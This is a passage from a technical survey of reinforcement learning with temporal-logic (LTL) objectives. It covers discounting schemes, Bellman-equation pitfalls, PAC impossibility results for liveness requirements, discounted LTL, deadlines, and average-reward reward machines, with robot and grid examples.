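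They use ordinary discounting with a single γ. Their theorem states that for some γ close enough to 1, a policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. But for GF g there is only one accepting set, so the learner earns the reward each time it visits g. This is the reward from the 2018 example of the safe route and the gamble, where a γ closer to 1 made the learner more likely to gamble. Bozkurt and colleagues note that the method may miss a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) also call it flawed in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, and credit Hahn, Perez and colleagues with showing this in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*.

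The 2023 version by Hasanbeig and colleagues keeps the theorem but removes the problem by adding the option of a state-dependent discount factor. The factor is a constant η below 1 when the learner has just earned a reward and 1 otherwise. Delays between rewards then don't reduce the return, so every run with infinitely many rewards has the same return.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues arrived at a similar idea in 2019, but in their version waiting slightly lowers the return. In an accepting state the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is closer to 1 than γ_B. If every state on a run is accepting, the return is (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …), which is 1.

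Consider a run that visits an accepting state every ten steps. Its return G, counted from an accepting state, consists of the reward there and of the same return again ten steps later, after one discount of γ_B and nine of γ. So G = (1 − γ_B) + γ_Bγ⁹G, which gives

G = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_Bγ⁹).

The run satisfies the requirement, so G should be 1. With γ_B = 0.99, G is about 0.10 for γ = 0.99, 0.92 for γ = 0.9999 and 0.99 for γ = 0.99999. When the two factors are equal, the scheme reduces to a single discount factor, and G approaches 1/10, the frequency of accepting steps, as that factor goes to 1.

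It may seem simplest to leave γ_B at 0.99 and push γ as close to 1 as possible. But γ_B has to approach 1 as well, for the same reason as ζ. A run that makes k accepting visits and then fails can earn up to 1 − γ_Bᵏ, and this disappears only if γ_B goes to 1. At the same time, a run that succeeds must not lose much through waiting. For an accepting state to which the run keeps returning, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value is at least

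1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) − n(1 − γ)),

where n depends on how long the run takes to return. This goes to 1 only if (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0, so γ must approach 1 faster than γ_B does. One way to ensure it is to set 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)².

The following table compares three policies. The first always accepts once every ten steps. With probability 0.6, the second accepts at every step, and otherwise it never accepts. The third takes 100 accepting steps in a row and then none. For the single discount factor, the figures are returns with a reward of 1 − γ per accepting step, so the highest possible return is 1.

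| Reward scheme | Every ten steps | Gamble | 100 steps, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| One discount, γ = 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| One discount, γ = 0.9999 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Two discounts, γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Two discounts, γ_B = 0.9999, γ = 0.99999 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Two discounts, γ_B = 0.9999, γ = 0.9999999 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
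| Random ending, ζ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Random ending, ζ = 0.9999 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In the fifth row, raising γ_B toward 1 with γ fixed makes the learner choose the gamble. A longer cycle has the same effect. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a policy that accepts once every 1,000 steps gets a return of only about 0.50, although it never fails.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as γ goes to 1 and γ_B goes to 1 more slowly, the value of every state converges to its satisfaction probability. Each environment therefore has a threshold for γ above which the optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. The threshold depends on the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies and on how long runs take to settle and to return. A learner in an unknown environment doesn't know these quantities, and results from 2021 and 2022 show that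 no fixed choice of discount factors is right in every environment. In the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) criticises the methods that come with optimality guarantees because it is unclear how to choose the parameters on which the guarantees depend, and because the methods need a great many samples.

The discount on waiting breaks the tie in the one-state example. The accepting loop has value 1 and the idle loop has value γ, so a greedy policy takes the accepting loop. With γ = 0.99999, however, the two values differ by only 0.00001, and the learner has to estimate them to about five decimal places before it can rely on the difference.

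Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 on two grid tasks, with 100,000 episodes each. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In the first task, it had to reach one of two kinds of safe cell and stay there, without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 0.2 risk of slipping into an unsafe cell. The learned policy took a longer route without that risk.

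The second task is closer to the liveness requirements of an operating system or a traffic light. A robot in a nursery has to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger after each visit, and stay out of a danger zone. If the baby wakes up, the robot must notify an adult before doing anything else. The automaton has 47 states, the product has 940, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Under the learned policy, the robot goes back and forth between the charger and the baby, and takes the shortest path to the adult when the baby is awake.

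### Earlier rewards

With a random ending, rewards arrive late. If ζ = 0.99, a run reaches the sink after 100 accepting transitions on average. The first reward therefore takes an average of 400 steps for the alternating two-station robot and 1,200 for the coin-tossing robot. With ζ = 0.9999, both averages are 100 times as large. Until the first reward, the learner has no evidence that one behaviour is better than another.

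In their 2020 paper on reward shaping, Hahn and colleagues give the reward earlier. The run still ends with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition, but every accepting transition now gives a reward of 1, whether or not the run ends there. The learner maximises the undiscounted total reward.

This does not change the ranking of policies. Let E be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run ends. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can end only once, so the probability of reaching the sink is (1 − ζ)E. A policy that maximises the total therefore also maximises the probability of reaching the sink, and the earlier theorem applies. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − ζ), and a policy achieves it only if it satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

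The learner can also do without the random ending. With it, a run is still going after i accepting transitions with probability ζⁱ, so the learner can instead let every run continue and multiply the reward for the next accepting transition by ζⁱ. Hahn and colleagues summarise this rule as discounting whenever one has earned a reward, and they present it as a simplification of the scheme with two discount factors, whose two parameters depend on each other.

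Up to the constant factor 1 − ζ, the result is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = ζ and γ = 1. Waiting no longer reduces the learner's return, which makes long cycles harmless. But the idle loop is again as good as the accepting one, and in the one-state example both actions have the value 1/(1 − ζ).

### Values that satisfy the equation and are wrong

Setting γ to 1 also causes a second problem, which concerns the values themselves. Learning algorithms compute them from the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. For the reward with two discount factors and a fixed policy, it reads

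- V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · (average of V over the next states), if s is accepting;
- V(s) = γ · (average of V over the next states), if it is not.

Xuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. From s₁, action α leads to s₂ and action β leads to s₃, and the run then stays in that state forever. Only s₂ is accepting, so α is correct and β leads to livelock. The equation for s₂ is V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂), and its only solution is 1. The equation for s₃, with γ = 1, is V(s₃) = V(s₃), which every number solves. The true value of s₃ is 0, but if a learner's estimate reaches 2, the error is zero, so the estimate is not corrected and the learner chooses β.

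Any loop without an accepting state has this property. Inside it, the equation only relates the values of the loop's states to one another, and it holds whenever they are all equal. With γ = 1, the Bellman equation therefore does not determine how bad a livelock is.

The learner therefore depends on its initial values. Bozkurt and colleagues had already warned of this in 2019, when they criticised the random ending. If all the values start at 1, Q-learning can never lower any of them, because every update replaces a 1 with an average of 1s, so all policies look perfect. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues kept γ below 1. The equation for s₃ then becomes V(s₃) = γV(s₃), and its only solution is 0.

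However, values are corrected very slowly when γ is just below 1. If V(s₃) starts at 1 and each update multiplies it by 0.99999, it takes about 69,000 updates to fall to 0.5. Until then, a learner may still favor the livelock.

Several later methods nevertheless allow γ = 1, including the option in the 2023 paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues. Xuan and colleagues found a condition under which this is sound. They call a set of states rejecting if the policy's runs can settle in it and it contains no accepting state. If γ < 1, the true values are the only solution of the Bellman equation. The same holds for γ = 1 if the value of every state in a rejecting set is fixed at 0.

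The proof works backwards from the sets of states where the run ends up. In a set with an accepting state, the run keeps returning to accepting states and each visit applies the factor γ_B, so the equation's only solution there is 1. The values in rejecting sets are 0 by assumption. The run eventually leaves all other states for good, and their values follow from where it ends up. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) makes the same assumption about rejecting sets for dynamic programming, which computes values by repeatedly applying the equation to all states. With γ = 1, the reward does not meet either of the usual conditions for this method, a unique solution and a discount at every update.

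A table of values can meet the condition even when the environment is unknown. If every entry starts at 0, the entries in a rejecting set stay at 0, because each update there only averages other entries of the same set. The same researchers later tested this on the nursery task with a policy they had trained by Q-learning. The product now had 1,040 states, and runs could settle in either of two accepting sets or in a rejecting set of four states.

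With starting values of 0, γ = 1 and γ_B = 0.99999, dynamic programming came within 0.008 of the true satisfaction probability in every state. Other starting values led it to a wrong solution. Lowering γ_B raised the largest error to 0.07 at γ_B = 0.9999 and to 0.45 at γ_B = 0.999, where the value was almost useless as an estimate of the probability in at least one state. This error comes from the credit that failing runs collect when they pass through accepting states, not from the starting values.

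Neural networks break the condition even if they start at 0. All states share the same weights, so when training raises the value of an accepting state, it also changes the values of other states, including those in the rejecting set. The equation does not return those values to 0, since any value common to the whole rejecting set satisfies it there.

The researchers trained a small network in three ways, with γ = 1 and γ_B = 0.999. The first started from ordinary random weights, and the second started with outputs close to 0. The third left out the rejecting states and used 0 for their values in updates. In all three, the training loss, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the Bellman equation, fell below 0.00001, but only the third was accurate. In the second, the values in the rejecting set rose soon after training began and then stayed at a wrong level.

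The network can therefore overestimate the value of a livelock even when its loss is low. The third version worked because the researchers could find the rejecting set by graph search, which a learner in an unknown environment cannot do.

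## The impossibility results of 2021 and 2022 and the weaker requirements offered in reply

The rewards of 2018 to 2020 rank policies correctly only if a parameter, γ or ζ, is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. In late 2021, two groups independently proved that better reward design cannot remove this dependence. One showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee a good policy for a liveness requirement after a known number of samples. The other showed that no discounted reward ranks policies correctly in every environment. Researchers have responded by either assuming some fact about the environment or changing the requirement.

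### Two environments that look the same

Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the learning algorithm takes N samples of the environment's transitions and returns a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, so the user can calculate beforehand when to stop sampling. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

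Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "a holds at the first two steps" is finitary, with H = 2. The formulas F goal, GF a and FG a are not finitary, and neither is the safety property "never enter q", because a run that has avoided q for H steps can still enter it later.

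The proof uses two environments in which a robot starts in state g and the requirement is F h. In the first, action 1 leads to state h with probability p, and action 2 leads to state q with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. In both, the robot stays in g with probability 1 − p after either action, and it can never leave h or q. A robot that always takes the action leading to h reaches h with probability 1, and one that always takes the other action ends in q with probability 1.

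Until the robot first leaves g, it observes the same thing in both environments. The probability that N samples include an exit is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a million samples and p = 10⁻⁸, this bound is about 1%, so in at least 99% of training runs the learner has to guess which environment it is in.

A lucky guess cannot rescue the guarantee. Every policy leaves g sooner or later, because both actions lead out of it with probability p. Leaving by action 1 means success in one environment and failure in the other, and the reverse holds for action 2. A policy's success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, and for ε below 1/2 no policy is good enough in both. If the learner has seen no exit, then in at least one of the environments it returns a bad policy with probability at least 1/2. Its total failure probability there is at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and keeping this below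 δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁸, N must be at least 160 million. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, and since N must not depend on p, no N is large enough for every p. This holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without first reaching that state, so the obstacle is not poor exploration.

With other labels, the same construction works for every formula that is not finitary. For GF b, only h needs the label b, so a run satisfies GF b exactly when it reaches h. For more complicated formulas, g, h and q become chains and cycles of states. The construction needs a loop where staying forever gives one outcome and leaving, however late, can give the opposite one. Yang and colleagues proved that every formula that is not finitary has such a loop by examining the formula's Rabin automaton. For GF b, the loop is a stretch without b,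 which could be the start of a livelock or just a long wait.

### Experiments with existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues then tested whether existing methods need more samples as p falls. They built 15 methods by combining each of five reward schemes, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with Q-learning and two variants of it. On the task F h, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They repeated each setting many times to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

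For Q-learning with two discount factors, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 for every p as the number of samples grew. But the number of samples needed to reach a frequency of 0.9 rose steeply as p fell. By the formula above, any method needs at least 16 samples for p = 0.1 and about 1,600 for p = 0.001. The other methods behaved similarly, and the pattern also held for all the methods on a grid task adapted from Sadigh and colleagues. These methods learn the task, but a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop training.

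How much this matters depends on the requirement. With p = 10⁻⁸, even the best policy needs 10⁸ steps on average to reach h, which is about three years at one step per second. Few designers would care about a success that comes so late, which is a reason to put a deadline in the requirement. The result is more worrying for "never enter q", because a million samples will usually show no difference between a safe action and one that is certain to lead to q eventually if the robot keeps repeating it.

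### Slow success and livelock under discounting

Suppose a robot must reach a goal once and can choose between two routes. The short route takes one step and reaches the goal with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot circles forever. The long route takes 20 steps and always reaches the goal. If arriving earns a reward of 1, the discounted returns are 0.9γ for the short route and γ²⁰ for the long one. With γ = 0.99 they are 0.89 and 0.82, so the robot learns to take the short route and livelocks in one run out of ten.

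The ranking of the two routes reverses where γ¹⁹ = 0.9, at a γ of about 0.9945. This threshold rises to about 0.9995 if the long route takes 200 steps, or if it still takes 20 steps but the short one succeeds with probability 0.99. Any γ the designer picks is too low for some environment.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward for F goal guarantees, in every environment, that an optimal policy maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, even if the reward may depend on the whole history. Their example has two actions. "Rush" reaches the goal at once with probability r and otherwise fails for good. "Wait" takes the robot to a waiting state, which it leaves for the goal with probability x at each step.

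The proof starts by assuming that some reward and some γ always rank these actions correctly. It then goes through three steps:

1. If r = 1 and x = 0, waiting is a livelock, so rushing must have the higher return, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, everything after some step t is worth less than half this margin. If x is positive but tiny, the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The return of waiting has then hardly changed, and rushing is still ahead.
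3. If r is now slightly below 1, rushing stays ahead. But waiting now succeeds with probability 1 and rushing does not, so the ranking is wrong.

A slow success and a livelock look alike for the first t steps, and those steps determine almost all of a discounted return. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this example with r = 1/2 and a reward of 1 for each step spent in the goal. With γ = 0.99, rushing has the higher return once the average wait exceeds 99 steps, so a learner that maximizes return will choose a 50% chance of success over a certain success that takes 100 steps on average.

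This proof covers only translations that leave the environment unchanged, whereas the methods of 2018 to 2020 add automaton states and random endings. Alur and colleagues therefore also considered translations that may change the environment, as long as each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the old one. They proved, with an example about safety, that no such translation into discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy with nearly the best return also has nearly the best satisfaction probability. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) state the same for F goal in their summary of these results in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*.

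This is because a small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted return only slightly but can change a satisfaction probability from 0 to 1. With r = 1 and x = 0, rushing is best and waiting is a livelock. With r = 0.999999 and x = 0.000001, waiting is best because it always succeeds eventually. A translation that has no access to the probabilities must produce the same rewards for both environments. If those rewards rank waiting first in the second environment, however close it is to the first, then the return of waiting in the first environment must be arbitrarily close to the best. An algorithm that finds a policy with nearly the best return could therefore output the livelock.

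Alur and colleagues left open whether long-run average rewards avoid the problem. They also noted that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggested that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

### Knowing the smallest transition probability

Knowing a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition can be enough to restore the guarantee. If an action has an exit, the probability that n tries all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, 688 tries bring this below 1 in 1,000. In the mirror-image environments, the learner would by then almost certainly have seen an exit.

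Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, built a PAC algorithm for reachability on this assumption. For each state it keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the best probability of reaching the goal. At first L is 0 and U is 1 everywhere except in the goal, where both are 1. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

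- It simulates a run, choosing actions that look best according to the current bounds, until the run reaches the goal or starts looping.
- It updates the bounds of the visited states from the transitions it has counted.
- If the run was looping in an end component, it lowers U for all states of that component to the value of the best action that leads out, or to 0 if there is none.

It stops when U and L at the start are close enough together.

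Palasamudram and colleagues state the same updates explicitly. The algorithm reduces each observed frequency by a safety margin, which shrinks with more tries. It counts the leftover probability as certain failure in L and as certain success in U. Suppose the robot has tried the short route 10,000 times and reached the goal 9,000 times, and the algorithm has already determined that circling cannot reach the goal. If each estimate is allowed a 0.001 probability of error, the margin is about 0.02, so L is 0.88 and U is 0.92.

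Lowering U in end components is necessary because U would otherwise stay at 1 in a livelock, just as the Bellman equation with γ = 1 leaves a wrong value there uncorrected. The correction requires knowing which sets of states are loops without an exit. In an unknown environment, p_min makes it possible to identify these sets, because an exit is very unlikely to stay hidden after enough tries.

Ashok and colleagues report that their algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. An earlier method from 2014 used the same assumption, but it had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before updating a single value, even in a system with 12 states and no choices. The new algorithm can also stop at any time and report the current gap between U and L. But Yang and colleagues point out that the gap may still be 1, in which case the user has learned nothing.

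Ashok and colleagues call p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings, such as models of chemical reactions, where bounds on the reaction rates are usually available. The assumption is harder to justify for a robot among people, where nobody can rule out an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. If the assumed p_min is too high, the guarantee no longer holds. Palasamudram and colleagues avoid the assumption by guessing ever smaller values, but their method then has no finite-time guarantee.

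An algorithm for reachability is also useful for liveness, because the highest probability of satisfying a liveness requirement equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Whether an end component is accepting depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

### Knowing how long runs take

The required knowledge can also be about time. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm needs the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long runs take to settle into their long-run behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), by Perez and colleagues, uses a related quantity, the ε-recurrence time T, which is the number of steps after which a finite run has, with high probability, shown the recurrent behaviour of the infinite run. Given T, the algorithm covers all LTL formulas, including GF a ∧ GF b, and needs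 a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Experiments suggest that it needs fewer samples than the proven bound.

In the mirror-image environments, knowing T is about as useful as knowing p, because a robot needs about 2.3/p steps to leave g with probability 0.9. That is 230 million steps if p = 10⁻⁸. In other environments, p_min can be a poor guide to T. If a robot needs 30 heads in a row from a fair coin to get through a door, p_min is 1/2, but the robot needs about two billion tosses on average. Conversely, if every action has a side effect with probability 10⁻⁸, p_min is tiny, but T may be short because such a rare event hardly matters at a tolerance of 0.01.

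Ashok and colleagues object that the mixing time can be exponential in the size of the environment and is at least as hard to compute as the answer. A designer who can't compute it would have to estimate it from experience with similar systems.

For reachability alone, a PAC guarantee requires less information about time. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee obtained one in 2024 using the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the goal in the runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the same idea to two-player games.

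Such an average helps because it lets the learner set a time limit on runs. If successful runs take D steps on average, at most a fraction ε of them take longer than D/ε steps, so stopping every run after D/ε steps lowers the success probability by at most ε. For the long route above, D is 20, so with ε = 0.05 the learner can replace "reach the goal" with "reach the goal within 400 steps". That requirement is finitary, so a PAC algorithm exists for it. For the best policy in the mirror-image environments, D is 1/p, so the time limit again depends on p. A bound on D rules out environments in which p is too small.

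### Discounting the logic

The other reply is to change what the formula means. Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. For F goal with parameter 0.1, the run must reach the goal within a number of steps drawn from a geometric distribution with mean 10. A run that arrives at step n meets this limit with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula ranks policies as a discounted reward with γ = 0.9 would, and the robot with two routes would again choose the short one.

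In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues criticised geometric LTL because its meaning is unclear when operators are nested. They study discounted LTL instead, in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. For a discount factor λ below 1, F p has value λⁿ if the run first reaches p at step n, counting from 0, and G p has value 1 − λⁿ if the run first violates p at step n.

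Discounting restores the PAC guarantee because a wrong guess in the hard environments now loses very little value. In the mirror-image pair with p = 10⁻⁸, the robot reaches h so late that with λ = 0.99 even the best policy has a value of about one millionth for F h. Every policy is therefore within one millionth of the best, and a learner that guesses wrong still meets its tolerance. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the guarantee to a wider class of objectives. Roughly, an objective is continuous if, for every tolerance, some fixed number of steps determines its value up to that tolerance, whatever happens later. Discounted rewards and discounted LTL have this property. A requirement that is simply true or false has it only if it is finitary.

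But the same insensitivity to late events weakens liveness. In discounted LTL, the value of GF b is 1 minus the largest penalty for any wait. If both operators use the same λ, a wait that starts at step n and lasts m steps has the penalty λⁿ(1 − λᵐ). For the two-station robot that alternates between A and B, with λ = 0.99, the largest penalty is for the three-step wait after it first serves B. That penalty is 0.99³(1 − 0.99³), or 0.029, so the value of GF b is 0.97.

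Now suppose the robot abandons B at step 1,000 and serves only A from then on. The penalty for this endless wait is about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.00004, far below 0.029, so the value of GF b is still 0.97, the same as for the robot that never abandons B. Starvation that starts after about step 353 does not lower the value. Raising λ to 0.999 only moves this point to about step 5,800.

Discounted LTL can also require more memory. The formula "p always holds and p eventually fails" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, but in discounted LTL it has a value of up to about 1/2. For λ = 0.99, the robot gets this value by staying where p holds for 69 steps and then leaving, so it has to count to 69. The number grows as λ approaches 1. If different operators have different discount factors, Alur and colleagues show that the best policy may need unlimited memory. If all operators share one factor, the value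 can be computed by a reward machine, a finite machine that gives rewards according to what has happened so far. Any algorithm for discounted rewards can then maximise those rewards. A PAC algorithm exists whether the operators share one factor or have different ones.

### Finite runs and deadlines

Finite-trace logic (LTLf) keeps the LTL operators but evaluates them on runs that end after a fixed number of steps. This makes every formula finitary, but liveness requirements lose much of their meaning, because GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step. If p holds at the last step, GF p is true because p holds at or after every step, and FG p is true because p holds from the last step on. Conversely, both formulas require p at the last step, since no later step exists.

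For the two stations, this would require the robot to serve both A and B in the final step, so GF a ∧ GF b is unsatisfiable. Whether a run satisfies GF b alone also depends on where the run is cut off. The alternating robot serves B at the third of every four steps, so it satisfies GF b in a run of 999 steps and violates it in one of 1,000.

A deadline expresses the intention better. "Reach the goal within k steps" abbreviates "goal, or X goal, or XX goal" and so on, up to k steps ahead. The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a run that misses it violates the requirement however the run continues. It also makes the requirement finitary.

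To be finitary, a requirement for a recurring task needs a limit on its total duration as well as a deadline on each wait. "Serve B at least once in every 100 steps, forever" is a safety property, but it cannot be confirmed in any fixed number of steps, so by the theorem of Yang and colleagues it has no PAC guarantee. The table compares four requirements, using λ = 0.99 for the discounted one.

| Behaviour | GF b | Discounted GF b | B in every 100 steps, forever | B in every 100 steps, for 1,000 steps |
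|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates forever | holds | 0.97 | holds | holds |
| Alternates for 1,000 steps, then serves only A | fails | 0.97 | fails | holds |
| Serves B at steps 4, 8, 16, … | holds | 0.76 | fails | fails |
| Serves only A | fails | 0 | fails | fails |
| PAC guarantee in every environment | no | yes | no | yes |

Deadlines that apply forever have a further problem in random environments. Suppose each attempt to serve B fails with probability 1/2. A robot that keeps trying succeeds infinitely often with probability 1, so GF b holds. But with probability 1 it will also fail 100 times in a row at some point. Every policy therefore satisfies "B in every 100 steps, forever" with probability 0, so under this objective a policy that never goes to B is as good as one that keeps trying. Limiting the requirement to 1,000 steps makes the persistent policy better, because it is then extremely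 unlikely to fail 100 times in a row.

The designer also has to choose the deadline. In the two-route example, any deadline of 20 steps or more makes the long route best, and a shorter one makes the short route best. A deadline is easier to justify than a discount factor, since the designer can often say how long a wait is acceptable. But if no policy can meet the deadline, all policies are again equally bad, and a deadline that is far too generous allows needless delays.

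Once the number of steps H is fixed, translating the requirement into rewards is simple. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a reward of 1 at step H if the run has satisfied the requirement and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the satisfaction probability. The learner gets no feedback until the end of the run, which makes learning slow when H is large. Yang and colleagues derive a bound on the number of samples that contains a term proportional to H⁴, so doubling H multiplies this term by 16. The bound also grows with the size of the automaton, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A designer therefore has a reason to keep H small, but the requirement does not restrict what the robot does after step H. In the second row of the table, the robot satisfies the last requirement completely and then starves B forever.

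## Long-run average rewards and learning in the limit, 2022 to 2026

The limit-average reward, which is the long-run reward per step, has no final step after which a robot's behavior stops counting. A robot that alternates between A and B for 1,000 steps and then serves only A gets the same average as one that serves only A from the start. GF a ∧ GF b also has the same truth value for both robots, since no finite beginning of a run affects the formula. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) lists queueing networks, power grids and robots among the systems that suit the average reward, because they have no set end time and their steady state matters most.

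Discounted rewards cannot express every LTL requirement, and in 2021 Alur and colleagues left open whether average rewards can. Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition is not enough, because a learner may give up some probability of satisfying the requirement to get more frequent accepting transitions. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proved that average rewards can express every LTL requirement in every finite environment if the reward may depend on what has happened so far.

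### One stop for petrol

The paper uses a small deterministic example to show why the reward needs memory. At each step on the road, a car either waits or drives to a petrol station. From the station, it returns to the road on the next step. The requirement is to visit the station exactly once, written in LTL as (¬p) U (p ∧ XG ¬p), where p means that the car is at the station.

Suppose that the reward depends only on the current step, and let r be the reward for waiting. A car that refuels once and then waits forever has a long-run average reward of r, because the two steps of its trip don't affect the average. A car that waits forever without refuelling has the same average. Any reward that makes refuelling once optimal therefore makes never refuelling optimal too, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

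A reward machine with three states solves the problem. It records whether the car has visited the station never, once, or more than once, and it gives a reward of 1 for each step in the state "once". The average reward is then 1 if the car refuels exactly once and 0 otherwise.

This machine reads only labels, which is not enough in general. To make rare visits to g worth as much as frequent ones, a machine has to keep giving reward between visits, however long the wait. A machine that reads only labels would then also reward a robot that never returns to g, so the general construction reads the environment's states as well.

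### Committing to one loop

The construction is short if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities. It uses the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton, and gives reward only for simple components, which are accepting end components with only one allowed action in each state. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. A robot that keeps to a simple component's allowed actions visits every state of that component infinitely often with probability 1, so it cannot settle in a non-accepting part.

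The reward machine works as follows:

1. The designer lists enough simple components to cover every state that lies in any simple component.
2. Each covered state gets the action that the first component on the list containing that state allows there.
3. The machine tracks the automaton and pays 1 for each step from a covered state and 0 for every other step.
4. If the robot takes a different action in a covered state, the machine enters a sink state and pays 0 from then on.

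A robot that follows the prescribed actions can only move to components earlier on the list, so it eventually stays in one of them permanently. Committing to a component does not lower its chance of satisfying the requirement, because from a covered state it can do so with certainty. The frequency of accepting transitions no longer matters, since a loop with one accepting transition in 1,000 steps earns the same reward as a loop with one at every step.

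The two-station product has exactly one simple component, in which the robot serves in states 1 and 3 and moves in states 2 and 4. The alternating robot earns 1 at every step. The robot that only moves deviates at its first step, and the robot that serves only A deviates at its second, so both average 0. The coin-tossing robot also averages 0, although it meets the requirement with probability 1.

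The average can therefore be lower than the satisfaction probability, but the paper proves that it is never higher. It also proves that for every policy there is another whose average is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. The best average and the best satisfaction probability are therefore equal, and a policy whose average is within ε of the best also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best. No translation into discounted rewards can give such a guarantee in every environment.

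### Learning which transitions exist

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine must record the ones that the robot has taken. Its state consists of the automaton's state, the set E of product transitions seen so far, and a flag. The machine looks for simple components in the graph of E, as if no other transitions existed, and gives a reward of 1 in a covered state while the flag is up. A deviation lowers the flag, and a new transition raises it again and may change the list of components.

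The machine cannot keep rewarding a robot forever for staying in a component that has an undiscovered exit. A robot that stays there forever repeats each of the component's actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 it observes every possible outcome of those actions, including the exit. The exit is then added to E, and the component is removed from the list.

When the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only one state more than the automaton. Without that knowledge, it is much larger. In the two-station product, each of the eight state-action pairs could lead to either station, so E can be any subset of 16 transitions. That gives 65,536 subsets, even though the automaton has only two states.

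### A round after which every policy is optimal

To find a policy with the best average reward, the paper returns to discounting but raises the discount factor each round. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with γ = 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². For γ close to 1, the discounted return is roughly the average reward times 1/(1 − γ), which here is k. If two policies' averages differ by 0.1, their returns differ by 0.1k, up to a bounded error, so for large k the difference exceeds the tolerance. Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, from some round on only optimal ones are within the tolerance. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, there is a round after which every returned policy is optimal.

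The theorem does not specify which round that is. For the robot with a short, risky route and a long, certain one, the learner needs a γ of about 0.9945, which it first exceeds in round 181. If the short route succeeds with probability 0.99, the learner does not reach a large enough γ until about round 1,900. Until then, it may well return the policy that sometimes livelocks, and it cannot calculate the round without knowing the probabilities.

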